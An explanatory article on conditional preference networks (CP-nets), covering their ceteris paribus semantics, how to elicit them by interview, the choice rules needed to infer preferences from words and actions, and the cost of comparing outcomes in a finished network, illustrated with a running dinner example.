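# Eliciting preferences with CP-nets, and what must be assumed to read preferences from actions

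## What a CP-net is and what can count as evidence for one

A CP-net, or conditional preference network, is a compact way to describe someone's preferences among options that have several features. For each feature, it records which value the person prefers, everything else being equal, and which other features can change that preference. Computer scientists developed CP-nets for software that recommends or decides on someone's behalf, such as product configurators and online shops. The subject belongs partly to decision theory, which studies how preferences bear on choice, and partly to preference handling, the branch of artificial intelligence that elicits people's preferences and puts them in a form a program can use.

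The definition of a CP-net makes its meaning fairly clear. It is much less clear how anyone could know that a given network is the right one for a given person, because an observer has only what people say and do as evidence, and neither is a preference.

### Too many outcomes to list

A dinner might have three features, each with two possible values. The dish is fish or meat, the wine is white or red, and the table is on the terrace or indoors. The features are the variables, and an outcome assigns one value to every variable, such as fish, white wine and terrace. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes, which form 28 pairs. A patient diner could just about answer a question on each pair. But ten two-valued variables give 1,024 outcomes and 523,776 pairs, and twenty give over a million outcomes and about 550 billion pairs.

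*Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 1999), which introduced CP-nets, gives this growth as one reason why nobody can elicit preferences by going through all the pairs. Another is that the questions are hard. Each one requires the person to weigh two complete outcomes against each other, and *Preference Handling* (Brafman and Domshlak) notes that even one such comparison can be taxing when several aspects matter and trade off against one another.

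Such a list would describe a preference relation. Philosophers and economists do not all analyse preference the same way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), but here it means an ordering of outcomes. *o* ≽ *o′* means that the person likes *o* at least as much as *o′*, and *o* ≻ *o′* means that they like *o* strictly more. The relation is transitive, so whoever prefers *o* to *o′* and *o′* to *o″* also prefers *o* to *o″*. It is total if it orders every pair of outcomes and partial if it leaves some pairs unordered, and a strict order has no ties. A diner whose only opinion is that any dinner is better on the terrace than the same dinner indoors has a strict partial order, which ranks 4 of the 28 pairs and leaves the other 24 unordered.

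An unranked pair is different from a tie. In *Preference Modeling and Preference Elicitation*, Viappiani separates indifference, where each option is at least as good as the other, from incomparability, where neither is. Viappiani adds that incomparability can come from a lack of knowledge or from something intrinsic to the options. A diner who shrugs when asked to choose between two dishes could be indifferent or could find them incomparable for either reason.

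Since listing is infeasible, one has to exploit structure in the preferences. Decision analysts had a well-established method, which was to give every value of every variable a number and add the numbers up. The dinner takes six numbers, and twenty two-valued variables take forty. But an additive score makes every preference unconditional. If white wine scores higher than red with fish, it also scores higher with meat, because the dish adds the same number whichever wine is served. Brafman and Domshlak give the example that anyone who takes milk in their coffee would also have to take it in their tea.

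CP-nets came from an attempt to keep the compactness without that restriction. They also build on an older idea, that everyday statements of preference carry an unspoken "all else being equal". Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, trace the philosophical analysis of such statements to Halldén's work of 1957, and credit Doyle and colleagues with a logic for them in 1991. In 1999, Craig Boutilier, Ronen Brafman, Holger Hoos and David Poole contributed a graph that shows which preferences depend on which variables. In 2004, with Carmel Domshlak, they published *CP-nets*, the fuller treatment that most later work starts from. Ben-Gurion University's record of the paper lists 787 citations in the Scopus database.

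One early application was a tool for presenting medical records. A physician specifies, for example, that the X-ray should appear in one form if the CT image is hidden and in another if it is on screen, and the software computes the best layout. CP-nets are still in use. *Efficient skyline query processing with user-specified conditional preference* (Ke et al., 2025) applies them to database search. Much of the later research, including *Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (2024), is about how to obtain the network.

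### The dinner network

To construct a CP-net, we ask the person to name each variable's parents, which are the other variables whose values can affect which value of that variable they prefer. Suppose our diner says that their preferred wine depends on the dish and that there are no other dependencies. Then the dish is the wine's only parent, so the graph has a single arrow, from dish to wine, and the place is unconnected. Each variable also has a preference table, with one row for each combination of its parents' values. Here are all the rows for the dinner.

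| Variable | Parent | When | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish | none | always | fish ≻ meat |
| Wine | dish | the dish is fish | white ≻ red |
| Wine | dish | the dish is meat | red ≻ white |
| Place | none | always | terrace ≻ indoors |

Four rows now replace 28 pairs. This reduction depends on each variable having few parents, because a variable with *k* two-valued parents needs 2^*k* rows. A CP-net with 20 two-valued variables, each with at most two parents, needs at most 80 rows.

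A row must be read ceteris paribus, which means with all other variables at the same values. Boutilier and colleagues borrow an illustration from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He meant that a round table beats a square one that is otherwise much the same, not that any round table beats any square table, whatever its height or price.

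So each row gives preferences over swaps, which are pairs of outcomes that differ in exactly one variable. Each of the eight dinners differs from three others by a swap, one per variable, which gives 8 × 3 / 2 = 12 swaps. The row for the dish determines the preference in four of them, because fish can replace meat with either wine and in either place. The row for the place covers another four. Each of the two wine rows covers two, one on the terrace and one indoors. Together the rows cover all twelve swaps, but no single row covers any of the other sixteen pairs, which differ in two or three variables.

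What entitles one row to settle several swaps is an assumption about the person called conditional preferential independence. Split the variables into three groups, *X*, *Y* and *Z*, and fix the values of *Z* at *z*. Then *X* is conditionally preferentially independent of *Y* given *z* if, for all values *x*₁ and *x*₂ of *X* and all values *y*₁ and *y*₂ of *Y*,

*x*₁*y*₁*z* ≽ *x*₂*y*₁*z* if and only if *x*₁*y*₂*z* ≽ *x*₂*y*₂*z*.

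Let *X* be the wine, *Y* the place and *z* the value fish. The condition then means that, with fish, the diner prefers white to red on the terrace exactly when they prefer white to red indoors. If the same holds for meat, the wine is conditionally preferentially independent of the place given the dish. In a CP-net, once the values of a variable's parents are fixed, the variable must be conditionally preferentially independent of all the other variables. A missing arrow is therefore a substantive claim about the person. If the diner prefers white with fish on the terrace but red with the same fish indoors, the network above is wrong. It needs an arrow from the place to the wine, and the wine's table needs four rows.

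Unlike independence in probability theory, preferential independence isn't symmetric. The diner prefers fish whatever the wine, so the dish is independent of the wine, but which wine the diner prefers depends on the dish.

### Why the dish outweighs the wine

Put the diner on the terrace and leave them there, so that only the dish and the wine vary. The wine row for fish puts fish with white above fish with red. The dish row applies under any wine, and so in particular under red, which puts fish with red above meat with red. The wine row for meat puts meat with red above meat with white. In one line:

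fish-white ≻ fish-red ≻ meat-red ≻ meat-white.

This is a complete ranking of the four combinations, although the diner was never asked for one. The middle two are fish with red, which violates the diner's preference about wine, and meat with red, which violates the preference about the dish. The diner must prefer fish with red, so violating the preference about the dish is worse than violating the one about wine. The same holds for any parent and child in a CP-net. Boutilier and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, and it is, since no row specifies how important either preference is.

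The priority comes from the words "all else being equal". The dish row covers the case where the wine is red, so anyone who asserts it is committed to preferring fish with the wrong wine to meat with the right one. People usually mean much less than this when they say they like fish better. A diner might say "fish" when asked about the dish, picturing it with a glass of white, but choose the meat if only red were left.

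That diner prefers fish with white wine and meat with red, and the preferred wine also depends on the dish. The graph therefore has arrows in both directions, which form a cycle. These preferences are coherent because the diner simply wants dish and wine to match. Fish with white and meat with red are both at the top, and neither is above the other. Other cycles are incoherent. If the diner wants white with fish and red with meat, but also wants meat when the wine is white and fish when it is red, each of the four combinations is preferred to the next in a loop, so no ranking fits them.

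The 2004 paper proves that a network without cycles always has at least one ranking that fits it, and from then on considers only such networks. It defends the restriction partly on the grounds that plausible cyclic networks had been hard to invent, because variables in a cycle have to be equally important and variables usually aren't. But the diner who cares about the match doesn't seem far-fetched, and the paper concedes that web page layouts can work this way. One can always merge dish and wine into a single variable with four values, though that makes the list to rank longer.

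Indifference leads to the same difficulty. Suppose the diner is indifferent between fish and meat, all else being equal, but wants white wine with fish and red with meat. Then fish-white is better than fish-red, which is exactly as good as meat-red, which is better than meat-white, which is exactly as good as fish-white. Fish-white would then be better than itself, which is a contradiction. Someone who says "I don't mind, fish or meat" presumably means that they don't mind as long as the wine suits the dish, which is not a ceteris paribus statement about the dish.

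If the place can vary again, one can start from the worst of the eight dinners and improve one variable at a time, with a row supporting each change: meat-white-indoors, meat-red-indoors, fish-red-indoors, fish-red-terrace. A chain of improving swaps like this is called a flipping sequence. It shows that the diner prefers fish-red-terrace to meat-white-indoors, although they differ in all three variables and no row compares them. A preference that follows from the network in this way is called an entailed preference. For networks without cycles, Boutilier and colleagues prove that flipping sequences yield exactly those preferences that hold in every ranking compatible with all the rows, although finding a sequence can take a lot of computation in a large network.

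Some pairs have no flipping sequence in either direction. One such pair is fish-white-indoors and fish-red-terrace. The first has the better wine and the second the better place, and the four rows don't determine which matters more to the diner. A diner who ranks dinners by dish, then wine, then place will prefer the first, while a diner who ranks every terrace dinner above every indoor one will prefer the second. Both rankings satisfy all four rows. Such outcomes are incomparable, meaning that the network entails no preference between them.

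A CP-net can leave two outcomes unranked. In the 2004 paper, the person has a complete ranking of outcomes and the CP-net describes part of it, so outcomes are incomparable only because the network doesn't record how the person ranks them. Brafman and Domshlak instead treat the partial order itself as the model of the person's preferences, because a casual user is unlikely to supply enough information for a total order and many tasks don't need one. The network doesn't show whether the diner has a view about white indoors against red on the terrace and hasn't given it, or has no view.

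### From words and actions back to preferences

So far, the diner has stated the tables directly. In practice, we have to infer preferences from observable behaviour, including speech, and this requires an assumption about how a person's preferences lead them to say or do one thing rather than another. We call this assumption a choice rule. It specifies how preferences, beliefs and a menu (the set of options that was actually available) produce an answer or an action.

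Hansson, in *Preference-based choice functions*, argues that choice and preference are distinct categories. Treating choices as fully determined by preferences can be a useful idealisation, but it requires a method for deriving the choices, and Hansson wants one that gives sensible results even when the preferences are incomplete or cyclic. Someone eliciting preferences needs the same sort of rule, but must work backwards from the evidence to the preferences. What the rule must contain depends on whether the evidence is a general statement, a comparison, a choice from a menu, or a course of action whose results were uncertain.

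A general statement, such as "with fish I prefer white", is the richest of these and the closest to a row of a CP-net. It still needs a rule, because there are several accounts of which preferences would lead a person to say it. Under what Brafman and Domshlak call the totalitarian reading, and Viappiani the strong semantics, the speaker prefers every dinner of fish with white to every dinner of fish with red, even white indoors to red on the terrace. Under the optimistic reading, the statement means only that the speaker prefers the best dinner of fish with white to the best one with red. Another reading takes the statement to be about typical dinners, so somebody has to decide what counts as typical. The ceteris paribus reading covers only two swaps between red and white with fish, one indoors and one on the terrace.

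Brafman and Domshlak favour it because it is the weakest natural reading and so the least likely to support an unwarranted conclusion. Another reason to favour it is that, under the strong reading, a diner could contradict themselves just by mentioning two things they like. If the diner's remark about the terrace is also read strongly, they prefer every terrace dinner to every indoor one, including fish-red-terrace to fish-white-indoors, but the strong reading of their wine remark implies that they prefer fish-white-indoors to fish-red-terrace.

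Even so, the ceteris paribus reading requires that the speaker has considered the wine both on the terrace and indoors, or is at least right that the place makes no difference, and that they are reporting sincerely. Writing the row down does not verify any of these conditions.

A comparison is narrower because the person reports only that they prefer one named outcome to another. Its meaning is hardly in doubt, but it carries little information. "I'd rather have fish-white-terrace than fish-red-terrace" fixes one of the 28 pairs. To infer the whole row about wine with fish, the learner has to assume that the place doesn't affect the preference between wines. This is the independence assumption again, now added by the learner. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) studies learning from swap examples, which are comparisons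 between outcomes that differ in one variable, as here. Such a comparison bears directly on a single row. If the diner instead prefers fish-red-terrace to meat-white-indoors, the reason could be the dish, the place, or both.

If people make no mistakes, the choice rule for a comparison is simply that they name the outcome they prefer. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses comparisons to learn the weights that a person gives to competing aims, under either a rule that treats answers as exact or one that allows some margin of error. The same answer supports a firmer conclusion under the exact rule, so any method that infers preferences from answers depends on an assumption about how people answer. A margin of error makes sense when options have scores that can be close together. Because a CP-net has no scores, a rule for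 mistaken answers has to take some other form, such as a fixed chance that the person picks the wrong outcome.

When a person chooses one of *k* items from a menu, Brafman and Domshlak read the choice as *k* − 1 comparisons, in each of which the chosen item is at least as good as one of the others. Suppose a waiter offers fish-red-terrace, fish-white-indoors and meat-red-terrace, and the diner takes the first. On this reading, the diner likes it at least as well as each of the other two, but the choice doesn't show how those two compare. The first of these comparisons concerns a pair that the dinner network leaves incomparable, so a choice can provide a comparison that the rows the diner dictated don't imply. In a doctoral thesis, Laing (2020) sets out to learn CP-nets from observational data because direct elicitation is not always an option.

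That reading assumes that the observer knows which options were available and that people choose the option they like best, which is also the starting assumption of revealed preference theory in economics. If the kitchen had run out of white wine and the observer didn't know, they would infer a comparison with fish-white-indoors that never took place. A diner who always accepts the waiter's first suggestion, or orders what they had last time, leaves the same evidence as one who has weighed all three. Viappiani notes that people are prone to decision biases, and that some elicitation methods can work with different assumptions about how a user chooses, while others cannot handle noisy responses.

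Incomplete preferences cause a subtler problem. A diner who has no preference between red on the terrace and white indoors will still order one of them, since the alternative is to go without dinner. The rule "takes the best" doesn't apply here because neither option is best, and an observer who applies it anyway will record a preference that doesn't exist. Hansson insists on a method that covers incomplete preferences, and this case helps show why one is needed.

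A system can also respond to a choice without treating it as evidence of preferences. In the medical-record tool, when a viewer zooms in on part of the CT image, the software treats the click as a constraint and rearranges the rest of the page around it, without changing the physician's CP-net.

Courses of action are the hardest to interpret, because people act on what they believe will happen. Both founding papers on CP-nets avoid this problem by assuming that the person knows the situation and that each action has one definite outcome. The sensible rule is then to take the action with the most preferred outcome. Brafman and Domshlak explain that an action with uncertain results is in effect a lottery. Choosing a flight, for instance, means choosing a probability distribution over arrival times. In the classical theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the person gives every outcome *o* a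 number *U*(*o*), its utility, and prefers lottery *p* to lottery *q* when the average utility under *p*, the sum of *p*(*o*)*U*(*o*) over all outcomes, is higher than under *q*. This requires preferences over lotteries to obey certain axioms, which people's preferences often violate. It also requires more than a ranking of outcomes, and a CP-net doesn't supply even a full ranking.

Suppose our diner is choosing between two restaurants, both with a terrace table. The first certainly has fish but serves only red wine. The second serves only white, and it has fish if the boat came in and meat if it didn't. By the chain above, the diner ranks fish-white first, fish-red next and meat-white last. Let their utilities be 1, *u* and 0, where *u* is between 0 and 1. If the diner believes that the boat came in with probability *p*, the second restaurant has an average utility of *p*, so they should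 go there when *p* is greater than *u*. A diner with *p* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.5 goes to the second restaurant, while one with the same CP-net and beliefs but *u* = 0.9 goes to the first. An observer who sees only where the diner went learns something about how *p* compares with *u*, but the CP-net specifies neither.

If the boat doesn't come in, the diner who reasonably gambled on it ends up eating meat with white wine, the worst of the four combinations. An observer who assumed that people choose the outcome they like best would conclude that this diner prefers meat with white to fish with red, the opposite of the diner's actual preference.

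## Building the network by asking the person directly

The simplest way to obtain a CP-net is to ask the person for it. Boutilier and colleagues designed CP-nets with this in mind. It needs less interpretation than other methods, because the person dictates the tables and nobody has to interpret their behaviour. The questions are easy to ask, but it is harder to tell whether the answers produce the right network. Even so, people often claim that CP-nets are easy to elicit, as Thomas Allen noted in a 2016 tutorial for AI researchers.

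### The interview

The questioner and the person first agree on the variables and their values. For our diner, the variables are the dish, the wine and the place, each with two values. The variables should include everything that matters to the choice.

Next, the questioner takes each variable in turn and asks which of the others could change the preferred value. "Could the wine or the table change whether you'd rather have fish or meat?" The diner says no. "Could the dish or the table change which wine you'd rather have?" The diner says the dish could. The diner prefers the terrace whatever the dish or the wine.

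This question is easy to misunderstand, since one variable can affect another without affecting anyone's preferences. If the kitchen serves only red with meat, the dish determines which wine the diner gets, but it may not affect which wine they would prefer. Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues separate constraints from preferences in *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences*. When a customer configures a product, the producer supplies the constraints, such as which components are compatible, and the customer can state preferences without considering them.

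The questioner then draws an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects, and checks that no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. The person doesn't have to see this graph. Brafman and Domshlak describe how to build it from ordinary statements. Someone who says "I prefer black sports cars to red sports cars" has stated a preference about colour that depends on the category of car, so the questioner draws an arrow from category to colour. In an experiment described in Allen's slides, participants instead drew a map of how they had made their decisions and filled in the tables themselves, after the experimenters had taught them the format with an example about sandwiches.

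Each table row then takes one question, such as "Suppose the dish is fish and the two dinners are otherwise the same. Would you rather have white or red?" The dinner network has four rows, so the diner answers four questions. The task is easier because no answer involves a number. Domshlak and colleagues observe that people often find it more intuitive to say they prefer red wine to white than to score red 0.7 and white 0.4, and with comparisons they don't have to choose scores carefully to keep them consistent.

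Finally, the questioner reads the network back to the diner. Repeating the four rows mostly catches mistakes in writing them down. The questioner learns more by asking about something the diner has implied but hasn't said, such as "So if there were only red wine left, you'd still take the fish?" If the diner says no, the dish row is wrong.

### How many questions it takes

Building the network for the dinner takes three questions about parents and four about rows. Those seven answers identify one network out of 488, which is Allen's count of the possible CP-nets without cycles for three two-valued variables. For five such variables, the count is about 160 billion.

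The row answers sometimes also reveal an unnecessary arrow in the graph. If the diner had said that the wine depends on the dish, but then chose white in both wine rows, the questioner could erase the arrow. Leaving it in would do little harm, because the extra rows would only repeat each other, whereas a missing arrow makes at least one row false. So it is sensible to include a parent when in doubt, although each extra two-valued parent doubles the length of the table.

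Suppose there are ten two-valued variables with at most two parents each. Because the graph has no cycles, we can list the variables so that parents always come before their children. The first variable has no parents and needs one row. The second has at most one parent and needs at most two rows. Each of the other eight has at most two parents and needs at most four rows. The total is at most 1 + 2 + 8 × 4 = 35 rows. With ten questions about parents, the interview has at most 45 questions, far fewer than the 523,776 pairs of outcomes.

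For *n* two-valued variables with at most *k* parents each, the same reasoning gives a maximum of

(*n* − *k*)2^*k* + 2^*k* − 1

rows. Alanazi and colleagues prove that this number is also a lower bound on the VC dimension of such networks, a measure of how varied a class of models is. In this case it means that there are 35 swaps on which people's preferences can come out in any combination whatsoever. Nobody can deduce one of those 35 preferences from the other 34, so a cleverer choice of two-way questions can't always get by with fewer than 35.

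The total depends heavily on *k*. Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith, in *Learning CP-net Preferences Online from User Queries*, conjecture that most human preferences depend on three to five other variables. With ten variables, a limit of three parents allows up to 63 rows, and a limit of five allows up to 191. With no limit there can be 1,023 rows, which makes the network barely smaller than a list of all outcomes.

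A limit of five can therefore mean 201 questions, including the ten about parents. Whether 45 or 201 questions is too many depends on who answers them. Brafman and Domshlak distinguish shoppers, who are reluctant to give much time or information, from people who configure a system they care about and will put in more effort. The physician who specifies how a medical record should appear belongs to the second group, and does it once for every later viewer. Boutilier and colleagues expect many users to be reluctant to complete every table, and warn that unnecessary questions will annoy them.

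### Finding a missing parent

People overlook dependencies. Suppose the diner had named no parents for the wine, so the questioner had written a single row, white ≻ red. To check it, the questioner asks whether the diner would rather have white or red with fish, and then asks the same about meat, keeping the diner on the terrace both times. The diner chooses white with fish and red with meat. Only the dish changed between the two questions, so the dish must be a parent of the wine.

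If the diner answers reliably, a changed answer shows that the preference depends on whatever the questioner varied. An unchanged answer is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, as an example from Guerin and colleagues illustrates. A customer is choosing a guitar, which can be a Gibson or a Fender, heavy or light, and gold or red. They prefer gold to red except on a light Fender, where they prefer red. If the questioner asks which color they prefer on a heavy Gibson and then on a heavy Fender, the customer says gold both times, and brand seems not to matter. Only asking the same question about the two light guitars reveals that brand affects the color they prefer.

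Other parents are impossible to miss. Boutilier and colleagues describe someone dressing for the evening who wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers are the same colour and a white one if they differ. Changing the jacket's colour changes the preferred shirt whatever the trousers, so one pair of questions is enough to show that the jacket is a parent.

A parent might matter in only one context, so the questioner would have to try every context to be sure of finding every parent. With ten two-valued variables, each variable has 2⁹ = 512 contexts, one for each combination of values of the other nine. That makes 5,120 questions, which would take more than fourteen hours at ten seconds each.

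The questioner can check a row by sampling. They set the parents to that row's values, pick values for all the other variables at random, and ask the row's question about two fully described outcomes. If the answer contradicts the row, something is missing from the network. If the person's real preference differs from the row in a fraction *f* of its contexts, the chance that *m* random contexts all fail to show it is (1 − *f*)^*m*. With ten questions, the questioner will miss an exception that covers a quarter of the contexts only about 6% of the time. But a row with two parents has 128 contexts, and with ten questions they will miss an exception that covers just one of them about 92% of the time.

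Missing a rare exception may not matter much, as long as the network will be used in contexts that are also varied. But if the restaurant is nearly always full indoors, the questioner should mostly ask about the terrace.

When a sampled answer contradicts the row, the questioner must find which variable is responsible. They compare that context with one where the answer agreed with the row. With two parents fixed, the two contexts can differ in up to seven variables. Starting from the first context, the questioner sets about half of these variables to their values in the second and asks again. If the answer changes, at least one of the variables just changed is a parent. Otherwise, there is a parent among the rest. Repeatedly halving the candidates finds a parent in at most three questions, though there may be other parents. Software can also search for parents from comparisons.

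### Answers that don't fit neatly into a table

When a variable has more than two values, each row needs a ranking of all of them. In the medical record that Boutilier and colleagues describe, the CT image has six presentations, because the software can hide it, show it whole, or zoom in on one of its four quarters. The physician ranks hiding it first and showing it whole last. A ranking of six values gives the preference within each of 15 pairs, but the questioner can get it with five questions by asking for the best value, then the best of the rest, and so on. Asking about pairs takes longer, and the person may prefer the first value to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, which makes a ranking impossible.

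More values also mean more rows for the children. One component of the record is a graph of electrical activity in the muscles, and the physician's preference about showing it depends on both the CT image and the X-ray. The CT image has six presentations and the X-ray has three, so there are 18 combinations. The physician covers them in two lines, one listing the cases in which to show the graph and the other for everything else. Across all six components, 13 lines replace 42 rows, for a document with 432 possible layouts. "Everything else" may include combinations that the physician never pictured, so the questioner should describe a few of them and ask whether the preference still holds.

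A diner who says "I don't mind" when asked to choose between fish and meat might like them equally, might be unable to say, or might mean that it depends. Contrasting questions help again here, by asking which dish the diner prefers with white wine and which with red. If the diner answers "fish" and then "meat", the preference depends on the wine, so the wine is a parent of the dish.

If the diner likes the two equally in both cases, the questioner can record a tie, but must also check that variable's children. Boutilier and colleagues show that a tie is safe if each child's preferences are the same for both tied values. If this diner wants white with fish and red with meat, the tie leads to the contradiction described earlier, and one of the answers must be dropped.

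When a diner can't say which place they prefer, the questioner should leave that entry in the table blank rather than record a tie. Suppose the diner is choosing between fish-white-indoors and fish-red-terrace. If the places are tied, fish-red-terrace is exactly as good as fish-red-indoors, which is worse than fish-white-indoors, so the network entails that the diner prefers fish-white-indoors. If the entry for the place is blank, the two dinners are incomparable. A questioner who records a tie whenever the diner can't say will therefore end up with preferences that the diner never expressed.

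The questioner can see any cycle in the answers as soon as they draw the graph. If the diner says that the wine depends on the dish and the dish on the wine, the questioner can fill in all four rows to check whether the cycle is coherent. If it is, the questioner can merge dish and wine into one variable. If it isn't, it is probably best to ask again about complete dinners, since a diner asked about dishes alone may have imagined a different wine with each one.

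Another sort of contradiction can arise when people volunteer statements in their own words. A diner might say "with fish I prefer white" and "on the terrace I prefer red". These statements conflict for fish on the terrace, although the graph has no cycle. A full table prevents this because it has a separate row for fish on the terrace, which the questioner would have to ask about. Domshlak and colleagues point out that people can often make a rational choice despite such a conflict. Suppose the diner also prefers fish to meat and has expressed no preference about the place. Then nothing they have said puts any dinner above fish with white wine indoors, so a system could offer that without resolving the conflict.

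The most troublesome fault is a badly chosen list of variables. Brafman and Domshlak describe a car buyer who prefers a BMW to a Toyota if the mechanical inspection report is good, but a Toyota to a BMW if it is bad, because Toyotas are cheaper to fix. If the questioner lists only brand and mileage, no arrow between them can express this. Sampling contexts won't reliably expose the omission, since none of the contexts includes the report. The buyer may instead answer the same question differently on two occasions, having imagined a sound car the first time and a wreck the second. By contrast, if a missing parent is already on the list, changing the described context reveals it. It therefore helps to ask early on whether the person would want to know anything else before answering.

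Values that are too broad cause the same trouble. If "fish" covers both grilled sole and smoked mackerel, the diner's answer about the wine will depend on which one comes to mind. Variables can also overlap. If the list included both the dish and whether the meal is vegetarian, the diner would have to compare fish with lentils while the second variable stayed fixed, and no such pair of meals exists.

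### What it takes to believe the answers

The person has described their preferences and the questioner has interpreted no actions. Even so, writing an answer into a table relies on a choice rule, which in this case links preferences to statements. Let **u** be a combination of values for a variable's parents, and let *x* and *x′* be two values of the variable. The rule is that the person says "*x* rather than *x′*, given **u**" exactly when

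**u***x***y** ≻ **u***x′***y** for every combination **y** of values of the remaining variables.

Answering these questions is demanding, partly because the person has to understand that everything else stays the same, even the wine when the question is about the dish.

The person also has to know the answer. With ten two-valued variables, a row for a variable with two parents covers 128 swaps, and a row for a variable with none covers 512. Nobody has thought about all of them, so the person generalises from the few that come to mind. Some people will have no preference until the questioner asks for one, but they will usually still name a wine, and the resulting row looks the same as any other.

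Asking directly also assumes that the person answers honestly. A dinner guest may say that they prefer the cheaper wine out of politeness to the host. The questioner and the person must also have the same outcomes in mind. Brafman and Domshlak assume that everybody knows what the variables are, and Guerin and colleagues assume that everybody knows what values the variables can take. But if the questioner is picturing a heated terrace and the diner an unheated one, they will agree on a row of the preference table that is true of one terrace and false of the other.

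In a network without cycles or ties, the answers for the rows cannot contradict each other, because every such network has at least one ranking that fits it. The four answers about the dinner can come out in 16 ways, and a diner who tossed a coin for each would still produce a consistent CP-net. An interview without contradictions is therefore no evidence that the network is right. The questioner can detect errors only by asking more than one question per row, in contrasting contexts or about implied comparisons, and even then a person who lies consistently will go undetected. Finding out how reliably people answer such questions requires experiments.

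The choice rule matters even when the person is well informed and sincere. The program that Guerin and colleagues wrote begins by asking a general question about each variable, such as whether the customer usually prefers a red guitar or a gold one. They tested it on simulated customers, who answer with the value they prefer in most rows of their own table. A customer who wants a light Fender in red but prefers gold in most rows therefore correctly answers "gold". Under the ceteris paribus rule, that answer would be false, because the preference doesn't hold for every guitar. The program treats the answer as provisional and revises it after asking about particular guitars. A questioner who skipped that step and recorded "gold ≻ red, always" would choose the wrong color for this customer's light Fender.

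## What the finished network settles and what it leaves open

A finished CP-net makes it very easy to find the best outcome. But comparing two outcomes can take too long to be practical, and for some pairs the network doesn't determine which is preferred.

### Finding the best outcome

To find the best dinner, we go through the variables, setting parents before their children. A variable with no parents gets its preferred value, and every other variable gets the value ranked first in the row for its parents' values. Boutilier and colleagues call this a forward sweep. For our diner, we set the dish to fish, choose white wine from the row for fish, and choose the terrace. The sweep takes one step per variable, however many outcomes there are, so six steps are enough for the medical record.

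The sweep also works when some values are fixed in advance. If the kitchen has run out of fish, we set the dish to meat, and the sweep gives red wine and the terrace. If there is only red wine, the dish is still fish, because the dish has no parents. This is how the medical-record software rearranges a page around the viewer's choices.

To prove this, we start from any outcome that has the fixed values, go through the free variables in the same parents-first order, and set each to the value ranked highest in its table given the current values of its parents. Every change is an improving swap, and the row that justifies it still applies at the end because the variable's parents already have their final values. Every free variable then has the value that the sweep would have given it. From meat-white-indoors, for example, we go to fish-white-indoors and then to fish-white-terrace. So a flipping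 sequence leads from every other permitted outcome to the one the sweep finds, and the network entails that the person likes that one best.

The proof needs both of its conditions, that the network has no cycles and that restrictions fix variables one at a time. For the diner who only wants dish and wine to match, the network has a cycle, so it has no parents-first order and no variable to start from. If the restaurant allows every combination except white wine on the terrace, two incomparable candidates are left at the top, fish-red-terrace and fish-white-indoors. Laing (2020), in *Conditional Preference Networks*, points out that finding the best outcome under arbitrary restrictions requires comparing outcomes.

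### Entailed or merely consistent

Given two outcomes, we use a dominance query to ask whether the network entails that the person prefers the first to the second. We use an ordering query to ask only whether ranking the first above the second is consistent with the network, which it is unless the network entails the opposite preference. If the network entails neither preference, the outcomes are incomparable and both orders are consistent.

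We can count such pairs for the dinner. The place has no connection to the other two variables, and the dish and wine together have four combinations, in the order fish-white, fish-red, meat-red, meat-white. One dinner is therefore better than another if it is at least as good in both respects, the place and the combination, and better in one. The undecided pairs are those where the better combination comes with the worse place. There is one for each way of choosing two combinations out of four, which makes six:

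| Indoors | Incomparable with, on the terrace |
|---|---|
| fish-white | fish-red, meat-red, meat-white |
| fish-red | meat-red, meat-white |
| meat-red | meat-white |

The rows order twelve pairs of dinners directly and flipping sequences order another ten, so the network orders 22 of the 28 pairs. Of the 40,320 possible strict rankings of the eight dinners, 14 fit all four rows. All 14 put the 22 pairs in the same order, but they differ on each of the other six.

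For a network without cycles, Boutilier and colleagues give a quick test that answers an ordering query in at least one direction. It checks each variable that differs between the two outcomes but whose ancestors (its parents, their parents and so on) have the same values in both. An outcome with the better value of such a variable can consistently be ranked above the other. For example, fish-red-indoors has the better dish and meat-red-terrace has the better place, so both orders are consistent and the two dinners are incomparable.

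The quick test can miss a possible ordering. Boutilier and colleagues describe another diner, who prefers meat to fish as a main course, wants fish soup before meat and vegetable soup before fish, and likes white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. Suppose two dinners both start with vegetable soup, but one has meat and white wine and the other has fish and red wine. The meat dinner has the better main course but the wrong soup and wine, while the fish dinner has only the wrong main course. The two are incomparable, so either can be ranked above the other. But the test considers only the main course, because the wine depends on it through the soup. It therefore shows that the meat dinner can be ranked above the fish dinner, but not that the fish dinner can be ranked above the meat dinner.

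Boutilier and colleagues prove that the test is enough to sort any set of outcomes without contradicting the network. An online shop can therefore use it to list its products in order, but the shop shouldn't conclude that the customer prefers the second product on the list to the third.

### What a definite answer costs

To establish that a preference is entailed, we need a flipping sequence, which may have to change a variable and later change it back. Suppose the soup-eating diner has fish soup, fish and white wine, and we want to know whether they would prefer fish soup, meat and red wine. They would, but we can't show this by changing the main course to meat first. That produces fish soup, meat and white wine, which is the best dinner of all, so no further improvement is possible. We have to change the soup to vegetable, then the wine to red, then the main course to meat, and finally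 the soup back to fish. Each of these four changes is an improvement.

How hard it is to find these detours depends on the shape of the graph. For two-valued variables, Boutilier and colleagues give a rule that never has to backtrack when the graph is a tree, meaning that each variable has at most one parent. The rule sets aside any childless variable that already has its target value, and otherwise improves a variable whose descendants cannot be improved. In the example, it changes the soup before the main course. Its running time grows with the square of the number of variables.

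In a polytree, a variable can have several parents, but the graph contains no loops even if we ignore the direction of the arrows. A program comparing two outcomes in such a network can make a change it can't undo. Suppose someone who always prefers black to white for both jacket and trousers is wearing white ones with a red shirt, and we want to know whether they would prefer a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt. If the program improves the trousers first, it can't turn them white again, since they always prefer black. If the number of parents per variable is limited, a method still exists whose running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of variables. But even with at most two parents per variable, the guarantee is only the seventh power.

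Beyond polytrees, the problem is NP-complete even when at most one directed path connects any two variables. A flipping sequence is easy to check once found, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Without this limit on paths, even the shortest flipping sequence can be exponentially long.

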